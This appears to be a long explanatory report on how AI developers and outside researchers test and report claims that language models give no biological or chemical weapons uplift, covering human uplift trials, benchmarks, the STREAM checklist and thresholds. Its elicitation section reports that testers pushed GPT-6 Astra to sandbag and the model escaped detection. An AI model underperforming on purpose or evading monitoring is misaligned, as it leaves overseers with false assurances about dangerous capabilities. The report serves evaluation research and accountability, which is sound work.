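# Reporting standards for findings that an AI model gives no weapons uplift

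## What a finding of no weapons uplift claims

A no-uplift finding is a published conclusion that an AI model gives people no meaningful help towards building a weapon, or less help than some stated amount. AI developers publish most of these findings when they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers publish others. Nearly all concern biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all concern large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer that reaches such a finding can release its model with lighter restrictions, so outsiders have good reason to ask how it reached that conclusion.

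Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other tools, usually an internet search. A chatbot that explains how anthrax spreads gives no uplift if a search engine turns up the same explanation in a minute. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early research and noted that a 2023 study had skipped this comparison. Small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, but no group worked with the internet alone. The study could show that the chatbots were useful to the students, but not that they were more useful than the internet.

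Developers report their tests in a system card, sometimes called a model card or model report, which is released with a model and describes how the developer tested it and what risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, about 16 of them on chemical and biological tests. Much of the argument in such a card depends on a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats.

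Whether a model reaches a threshold depends partly on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance. They can write better prompts, add search and analysis tools, allow more attempts and computing time, or train the model further on relevant material. A model that fails a hard laboratory question with one attempt and no tools may well answer it correctly after searching the literature and checking its draft.

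The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the evidence into three kinds by method. One kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score the model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, and a model earns credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 55.78%.

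In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, work with the model and judge what it contributed. Anthropic asked its experts to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

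A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group without it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people with Claude 4 models scored much higher. Each group had only eight to ten members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). It lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers, but it omits a 100-person study that OpenAI published in 2024.

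Only a human trial measures uplift directly. A benchmark involves no user, and a red-teamer estimates what people could have done without the model.

### Four claims under one name

The earliest findings came from studies that compared people with and without a model and found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced a gap of the size observed. Peppin and colleagues list two prominent cases: a study by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants, and the OpenAI study, in which 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates worked with or without GPT-4. A small trial can miss a real effect, so neither result shows that the effect was zero, and the RAND researchers presented their findings as exploratory. Peppin and colleagues nonetheless concluded that public models did not "meaningfully increase the risk" of a biological attack,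 which is a larger claim than the trials alone support. They also based this conclusion on the argument that information is an early step in the long process of carrying out an attack.

A different claim is that the model's help falls short of a stated threshold. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for models that can stand in for the scarce specialists whom novel weapons require. A model below this threshold can still give a great deal of uplift. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training work towards known weapons. In a defensive exercise on an imaginary crop disease, biologists worked alongside specialists in using language models, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. A finding that a model is below a threshold is therefore informative only to readers who know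 what that threshold is.

Developers also claim that a model adds nothing to what existing models already offer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic drew the same comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. The baseline here is another model rather than the internet, so the claim is only as reassuring as the finding on that other model. Access also matters, because only vetted users can work directly with Mythos 5.1. A general-release model that matched it without equivalent safeguards would give many more people the same abilities.

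The baseline can also be a model from outside the company. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. A developer could truthfully say that its new model adds little to what people can already download, even if the new model and the downloadable ones all help a novice far more than a search engine does.

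Finally, a developer may say that it cannot rule an ability out. Anthropic wrote this about Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and switched on stronger protections as a precaution. The statement means that the evidence was no longer good enough to support a negative finding, but readers can easily mistake it for one because the developer has not demonstrated uplift either. Similarly, as a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

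### Why a failure needs more explaining than a success

A model that passes a well-made test usually has the ability being tested, at least under the test's conditions. A pass can sometimes mislead. For example, OpenAI is retiring a protein-binding benchmark partly because some interim versions of its models worked out from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer. But this can happen in only a few ways, and testers can look for them in the transcripts.

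A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that published accounts may not let readers tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that testers didn't try hard enough to get around. Human trials can have negative results for other reasons too. The table lists six reasons for a negative result, each with the detail a reader would need to rule it out.

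| Why the result came out negative | What a reader needs in order to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The ability is absent | The best result in any run as well as the average; a single sound success is enough |
| Elicitation was weak | The exact model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and whether scores were still rising when testers stopped |
| The sample was too small | The number of people in each group, and the range of effects that fit the data |
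| The control arm had strong tools | What the control arm could use and for how long, and how well it did |
| The test was unlike the real task | Which step of which threat the test stands for, with a sample question |
| The model held back | Which safeguards were on, how often the model refused, and the score of a version without safeguards |

A trial can find no uplift for several reasons at once. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight participants in a real laboratory, where some used Claude and others only the internet, and saw no evidence of uplift. The protocols were fairly basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, so the model had little room to improve the results. Anthropic reported the number of participants and the control arm's performance, and said that the pilot was not strong evidence either way. Without those details, the words "no evidence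 of uplift" would have misled readers about how much the trial could detect.

Counting refusals differently can reverse a result. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%, which was the score of the experts' consensus answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as a success, the score rose by 16 questions to 90.00%. The true score may lie anywhere between the two, so it could be above or below the threshold. Safety training that makes a model refuse more often widens this range, and Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's tests.

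Testers can avoid most refusals by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to decline harmful requests. However, Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of hazardous biology tasks, though it believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to rule out. OpenAI reports that when its testers pushed Astra to sandbag, the model could escape detection. This is not evidence that Astra sandbagged its biology tests, but it weakens any assurance based on monitoring the model's reasoning.

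OpenAI calls its own scores "a lower bound" and says further prompting, more training, longer runs and different scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools or memory) might elicit more capability.

Sometimes a study finds no uplift because the model was not good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' transcripts from a 153-person laboratory trial in 2025 that had found no significant uplift overall. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice and that advice from 2026 models was more accurate. The trial's result therefore applies to the models of mid-2025 and cannot be assumed to hold for their successors.

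Researchers argue most about the gap between the test and the real task. Guerra at RAND says that testing the whole path from idea to attack is very hard, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Peppin and colleagues find the gap reassuring, because even if a model improves someone's plan, the attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply in effect that the need for laboratory skill is weak protection, since the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. Anthropic's pilot, in which novices coped well with basic protocols, slightly supports their view, but its eight participants are too few to settle the question.

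### Why the evidence is mostly biological

Developers publish more about biology than about any other kind of weapon. Anthropic observed in 2025 that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk. It said it focuses on biology because an infectious agent can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered the material barriers. McCaslin and colleagues add that chemical and biological misuse is well studied and there seems to be more agreement on thresholds there than in many other areas.

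Chemistry gets much less separate attention than biology. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category, so its finding that Astra falls below the upper threshold for chemical weapons rests on tests about viruses and proteins. The automated tests Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 are also all biological. Its chemical evidence comes from expert red-teaming, in which one chemist in three thought the model nearly worthless.

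### Where things stand in late 2026

The standard biology benchmarks have largely stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones. Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it can barely measure further progress. Anthropic's recent models score 0.55 to 0.59 on the virology test, against an expert average of 0.221, and the differences between their scores mean little. OpenAI says two of the four tests it uses for its High threshold may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them.

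Models still score low on some tests. On a set of 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes, against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI still classed the model as High because it passed the other three tests. Mythos 5.1 did poorly on a DNA-design test, but Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores track whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so the low score is not reassuring.

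The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are presumed to have crossed the lower thresholds, so the recent negative findings for them concern the higher ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, like Mythos 5.1, as having the CB-1 abilities that relate to known weapons, but not the CB-2 abilities. OpenAI finds that Astra does not reach Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

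The evidence for these findings is newer and less settled than the old benchmarks. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current Critical tests, narrowly in predicting how well variants of a harmless viral shell assemble (0.528 against a threshold of 0.600) and by a wide margin in predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter (0.45 against 0.75). OpenAI set three of the four thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the thresholds as preliminary. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 relies on red-teamers' observations that the model offered few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic says it holds the conclusion "with some uncertainty".

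## Reporting checklists and how system cards score against them

Researchers who report clinical trials use CONSORT, a published list of the details readers need to judge a trial. AI developers have no equivalent that they all follow. The closest for weapons tests is STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Three of its authors used it to grade some of that year's most detailed system cards, and every card fell well short of the standard.

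### The STREAM checklist

STREAM has eight authors. Most work at GovAI, an AI governance research centre; METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities; or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that built the Virology Capabilities Test. They began with a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, wrote in 2024 to analyse developers' weapons tests. The three lead authors reworked it separately, merged their drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They then had five people score two real system cards with a near-final version, to see whether different readers would give the same grades.

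The finished list has 28 items in six groups.

| Group | Items | What a developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat scenario the test stands for; the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent; a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote and checked the answer key; for open-ended answers, who or what graded them and how far graders agreed |
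| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model versions; the safeguards that were on and any attempt to get round them; prompts, tools, scaffolds and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | The number, qualifications, scores and working conditions of the people compared with the model, or the reason for having none and a substitute comparison |
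| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have overturned it; how the model may improve soon; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 items, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three apply only when another model does. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has 20 applicable items.

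Each item has a minimum level and a full-credit level. One item covers which scores count as evidence. At the minimum level, the developer must state whether a result on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, briefly justify them and disclose whether it set them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer would need to run harder tests.

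The elicitation items work the same way. The minimum is to list how the testers prompted the model, whether it had tools or a scaffold, and how they sampled its answers. Full credit requires the computing limits, the data used in any fine-tuning and, if possible, the prompts. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger computing allowance and the best of five attempts. If the cut-off were 60%, as in the undergraduate example, a developer that reported only the standard conditions would have ruled out an ability that its own fuller test did not rule out.

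The baseline items apply to a common claim in recent cards, that a new model adds nothing to what an existing one offers. STREAM lets a developer without human scores use another model as the comparison, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can look unremarkable next to its predecessor while absolute ability keeps rising.

A reader gives each item 1 point if the developer has supplied everything at the minimum level and all or most of the full-credit detail, 0.5 if it has supplied the minimum, and 0 otherwise. The reader repeats this for every benchmark in the card, except for the interpretation items, which can apply once to the whole card. Only information inside the card counts, so a developer that cites a benchmark's original paper for the human scores without reproducing them gets no credit for a baseline. A developer loses no points for withholding dangerous details if an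 independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the card.

McCaslin and colleagues consider that a card gives outsiders enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on all 28 items. A card therefore fails if it omits a forecast of how the model will improve in the next six months, which readers don't need to interpret a score, just as it fails if it doesn't identify the version tested, without which they can do very little with the score. The half-point grade exists partly to recognise developers who have made an honest but incomplete effort.

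STREAM also covers mainly benchmarks. It offers only preliminary advice on human uplift trials and none of the detailed criteria that red-teaming would need. Starting with benchmarks was reasonable in 2025, when they made up much of the evidence, but Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 stays below its upper threshold depends mainly on what expert red-teamers observed. A perfect STREAM score for that card would therefore be little evidence that the judgement is sound.

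The checklist also does not grade the tests themselves. A developer could describe a badly designed benchmark in full and earn every point, and McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the score directly to judge whether a model is safe. Some items are hard to enforce. For example, a developer must disclose any major limitations of a test, but an outsider who doesn't know of a limitation cannot mark the developer down for omitting it.

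### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had worked on STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the checklist. For most tests, two of them graded each item separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. Gemini's card had only one initial grader. The three sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalising the grades.

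The three graded cards came from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk and had published enough to grade. Some other developers had no card for their flagship model, or had written too little about these tests for a useful comparison. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the grades show what the better developers chose to disclose without that checklist.

| Card and test | Items met at least partly | Applicable items | Share |
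|---|---|---|---|
| o3, questions about faulty laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 | 19 | 26% |

These shares count half-met items as met, so they overstate how well the cards meet the checklist. They also vary between evaluations in the same card. In one card, OpenAI described the protocol questions, which it had rewritten from multiple choice to open-ended answers, much more fully than the long-form questions.

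The developers could have scored better by copying one another's reporting practices. Of the 23 applicable items, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards on some test, and eight of those were met fully. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but not the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not confidence intervals. Several of these omissions could have been fixed with a sentence, since the benchmark's own paper already gave the number of questions and the expert scores.

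All three cards failed to meet the same seven items, even at the minimum level. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them: a sample question, a proper description of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. These omissions are a particular problem for a no-uplift finding, because readers need the first two items to rule out an unrealistic test or weak elicitation, and without the third they cannot tell whether any result would have counted against the finding.

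Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have had reasons for these omissions. A sample question might reveal something dangerous, or leak into training data and spoil the test. Elicitation methods may help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues think most of these worries have workable answers. OpenAI published redacted questions with its 2024 human trial, and a single example is much less likely to contaminate training data than the whole benchmark. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to developers who don't state what would change their conclusion, because a company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may not be able to set a fixed rule in advance. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the company could later revise with an explanation.

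### How missing details change a reading

Their clearest case study concerns the virology test in the o3 card. OpenAI used a format where each question has one correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving virology problems. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires identifying every correct statement, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement.

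SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI had not ignored established practice. OpenAI had also clearly explained its changes to the protocol questions. But the case shows how easily a change of format can produce a false "no change", and it can also produce a false decline. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on the stricter version and o1 scored 59% on the easier one, so a reader who compared the scores without considering the formats would think that OpenAI's models had got worse at virology.

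Google's card charted Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests beside those of earlier Gemini models, and the new model looked somewhat better. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with published expert scores added. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The redrawn chart gives readers much more reason to ask how Google concluded that the risk was low.

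Reed and colleagues point out that the redrawn chart is also flawed. The experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, which makes the model look stronger than it was. Outsiders can fill some gaps in a card from other publications, but they cannot rerun the test in a matching format without the questions.

When a test is private, readers have only the developer's description of it. Anthropic reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of turning an agent into a weapon. Readers cannot tell from that description whether the questions ask a model to recall facts or plan a procedure, whether they call for a summary or fine technical detail, or how hard they are. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed would answer much of this.

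### Objections to the tests and to the conclusions

Some critics doubted the tests as well as the reporting. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight developers for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Nearly all the benchmarks with public descriptions had saturated. Ho and Berg regard a low score on such a test as a good sign but a high score as highly ambiguous, because the tests leave out much of what laboratory work involves. Models no longer get low scores on saturated benchmarks, so the results are hard to interpret.

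A test's reporting grade is a poor guide to its value, as Ho and Berg's doubts about ProtocolQA show. The test's designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg question whether these errors resemble real ones, and add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. This was the test on which the o3 card earned the highest share in Reed and colleagues' comparison, so readers knew a fair amount about how OpenAI had run it, but it may not have measured much.

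For tests without a public description, Ho and Berg say they can do little more than take the developers' word. Their main example is the human trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 card, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement on the internet-only group, which scored 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic did not disclose the scale's range. Ho and Berg accept that publishing the grading rubric might help an attacker, but they do not think that disclosing the range of possible scores or who carried out the red-teaming would.

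They also point to the developers' incentives. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to accept extra restrictions on its product, so it has some reason to test lightly or report little. Government institutes and independent groups have less reason to do so, but they test less often and may not get the newest models before release. In two of the outside studies that Ho and Berg mention, the researchers did not name the models. As a result, readers can seldom see how one company's model performs on another company's private test.

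Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. The published evidence did not show that language models let amateurs make bioweapons, but it did not rule this out either. Sceptics of the threat can fairly say that the tests skip the hardest parts, such as physical laboratory skill and access to equipment. Ho and Berg agree, but say that tests good enough to satisfy these sceptics would be too costly to repeat for each release. On this view, weak reporting undermines a decision that a model needs no extra protections, but not a decision to add them as a precaution.

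In the o3 card, OpenAI judged that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so just short of its High threshold. Of the four biological tests it reported, one was close to saturation, and on the others o3 matched or beat the expert baseline. OpenAI did not explain why these scores placed the model just below the threshold and not above it, and more detail about the tests would not supply that explanation.

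Google's reasoning was just as hard to follow. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet give consistent or complete help with the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. As evidence, it published six multiple-choice scores and a mention of red-teaming. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic gave more numbers, including a threshold for many individual tests, but seldom explained which tests its decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, for which it had switched on stronger protections, but that comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 was below the level that requires them. In the earlier card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also said that one set of biology benchmarks was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out an ability.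 For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the threshold on that set and did not repeat the warning.

Reed and colleagues allow that a company may have good reason to make an overall judgement from many sources, some of them confidential. But a developer can describe such a judgement without turning it into a formula. STREAM's interpretation items require the developer to state how much each test contributed and what else it relied on. A developer that met them would have had to explain why expert-level scores were compatible with a finding of low risk.

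### The cards of 2026

Reed and colleagues urged others to repeat their exercise on newer cards. Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of the 2026 cards, and the checklist still seems to be at version 1. Readers can still check the newest cards against particular items.

OpenAI has made the most progress on thresholds. In spring 2025 it set indicative thresholds for internal use, and Reed and colleagues encouraged it to share them more openly. Its card for Astra gives a numerical threshold beside the biological scores, so readers can see how close the model came to it, which they could not do with the o3 card. The Astra card also gives two versions of the tacit-knowledge score, one for each way of counting refusals, which is the kind of detail that STREAM's item on safeguards requires for full credit.

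Anthropic now reports results that do not fully support its conclusion, such as the chemists' conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, records that the company ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which answers one of STREAM's elicitation items. It also records that Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations for that model, in-house or external, so a finding about "chemical and biological" risk rested only on biological tests.

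Outside evaluators have begun to publish more as well. SecureBio releases its own report or statement beside the company's when it considers this appropriate, to keep developers from presenting SecureBio's findings out of context, and it publishes corrections. In a report on an OpenAI model that came after GPT-5.4, SecureBio described the answer formats of its question-based tests and disclosed that it had not systematically checked whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. Partly for that reason, it concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical biosecurity concern.

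For the other developers, the best recent overview is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One of its six domains, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, human uplift trials, outside review and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. The grades reflect the experts' own weighting and cover testing in general, so they can't replace a STREAM score. They do show how far apart the companies are, particularly when compared with what Ho and Berg found a year earlier.

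| Developer | Biological evaluations published by June 2025, according to Ho and Berg | Risk-assessment grade, July 2026, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten, for Claude Opus 4 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Four, for o3 and o4-mini | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Some, less comprehensive | C+ |
| Meta | Some, less comprehensive | D+ |
| xAI | None found | D- |
| Alibaba | None found | F |
| DeepSeek | None found | F |
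| Mistral | None found | F |
| Z.ai | Not reviewed | F |

OpenAI scored highest in this domain because it ran a wider range of tests and used more varied outside testers. The experts advised Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable and to establish who has the authority to stop a release. A reader of a Google card can therefore see scores and a conclusion without being sure who decided that the scores supported the conclusion.

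Meta's disclosures have improved from a low base. When it released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it had tested for biological threats, including in a human trial with novices, but gave no results, so outsiders could not evaluate the claim. Meta has since published a fuller safety framework with more detail on the threats it considers. The experts still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework.

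xAI has published a framework with thresholds, and the experts' complaint is that nothing happens when a model crosses one. They found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found large gaps in the company's testing. A negative finding from xAI would be difficult to use even with well-reported scores, because readers could not tell what the company would have done had the result gone the other way.

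According to the Future of Life Institute, the three Chinese companies in the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have published no safety framework, and the experts urged the French developer Mistral to publish a full one. Regulation partly explains the lack of frameworks from the Chinese companies. Chinese law requires security assessments before some services launch, and a national standard describes how to conduct them. But China has no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models or defines how to assess them, although the government has signalled that it intends to develop such standards. The Institute warns that Chinese and American companies are difficult to compare, because American companies tend to make voluntary public commitments while Chinese ones respond to regulators.

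Developers that are less open about biology are usually less open elsewhere, but not always. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports about their models, and the Stanford researchers wrote the reports for six others. Those six included all four developers for which Ho and Berg had found no biological tests, but also Anthropic, which had published more biological tests than any other developer.

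When a developer releases a model without any biological section, readers have no finding to check and no evidence from the release about whether the model gives uplift. This also affects other companies' findings. A developer arguing that its new model adds little to what people can already download relies on facts about the downloadable models, and several of those come from companies that had published no biological tests when Ho and Berg looked. Someone else then has to do the testing. RAND's researchers had examined more than 30 models by mid-2025, but a developer that makes this comparison in a system card still needs to test the older model under the same conditions as its own and report how it did so.

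### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers filling in a form, or on graders reading each card by hand. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that checklists are burdensome and duplicate work, and that AI developers have historically not adopted this kind of documentation widely. Their system instead collects results that are already public, combines records of how each benchmark was built, how each test run was set up and which model took it, and flags what is missing. They took the list of details to check from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about their needs.

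The system covers benchmarks of every kind, from mathematics to safety, and stores each score with its full context. For a score of 0.994 on a mathematics test, for example, it records the version of the test, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. Recording the virology test scores this way would have distinguished the test's two formats.

The first audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 100,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for. Where developers and outsiders had reported the same result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for settings and developers had filled in none. The automatic collection can miss details buried in a long document, which may explain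 part of the shortfall, but it would not easily explain why developers did so much worse than outsiders.

They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, and the rate of disagreement on biological tests could be higher or lower. Still, a model that scores a few points below a danger threshold in the developer's own run might well score above it in someone else's.

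Automatic collection is limited for weapons tests because many of them are private. A program can record that Anthropic's 33 questions have no public example, but only Anthropic can supply one. Ghosh and colleagues also leave out decisions that developers make before a test and seldom publish, such as what result would count as a failure. They leave these to pre-registration systems.

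## Thresholds and pre-registration

Ghosh and colleagues leave decisions about what a score means for safety to pre-registration systems. Suppose a developer tests a model, sees a score of 58%, and then announces that anything below 60% is safe. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developer based the 60% threshold on an analysis of the danger or on the model's score.

### From a threat to a verdict

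A careful developer assesses a model's weapons risk in five steps. First, it describes a threat model, which covers who might attack, with what sort of weapon, and what obstacles they face. Second, it sets a capability threshold for help with those obstacles. Third, it chooses a test as a proxy for that capability. Fourth, it sets a cut-off score on the test. Fifth, it applies a decision rule that combines the results of several tests into one verdict.

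STREAM (McCaslin et al.) illustrates these steps with invented examples. The attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. They lack skilled laboratory technique, so the ability of concern is giving PhD-level advice on technique that a novice can follow. The test is the one with the 60% cut-off, which covers faults in virology experiments.

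Another of their examples supplies a decision rule. A model moves up a risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold:

- it beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks;
- it raises novices' results by at least 30 percentage points;
- red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time;
- internal testers find a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel think it needs stronger safeguards.

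The rule is crude, since a model that raised novices' results by 70 points and met only one other condition would stay in the lower tier. But readers can see this and object to it, which they could not do if the developer had not stated the rule.

A cut-off can be a rule-out score, low enough to count as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, or a rule-in score, high enough to count as strong evidence that the model has it. Few tests can supply both. An easy test, like the one with the 60% cut-off, can rule an ability out but not in. If a test is as hard as the real task, a pass is alarming, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

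A score below a cut-off can be much stronger evidence than a score above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would score above the cut-off on an easy test. A reader who starts with even odds that a model is dangerous should drop to about 11% after a score below the cut-off, because only 5% of dangerous models score there, against 40% of harmless ones. A score above the cut-off should raise the estimate only to about 61%. If the model then falls short of the rule-in score on a harder test, the reader still knows very little. The developer could truthfully write that the model "did not reach our rule-in score", and many readers would take this to mean that the ability is absent.

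Anthropic's newer biology tests have this problem. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports two tests made with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model uses measurements of RNA sequences to predict how other sequences would perform and to design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, and Anthropic set one threshold at their 75th percentile and another at the best human score. In the second, the model predicts which variants of a harmless viral shell will assemble, and the threshold is the score of a standard protein software tool.

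Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design novel biological sequences. A model that failed them would probably lack the ability, so the tests can be used to rule it out. Mythos 5 passed the 75th-percentile mark on both parts of the RNA task and beat the protein software, as every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has done. The results can therefore no longer support a finding that the model is unable to design a weapon, though they don't show that it can.

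On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 mark and below two earlier models. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped steps the grading rubric rewards. It chose the more cautious reading and did not count the score as a real decline.

### Two thresholds, two verdicts

Anthropic defines two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to take a novel weapon from design to use.

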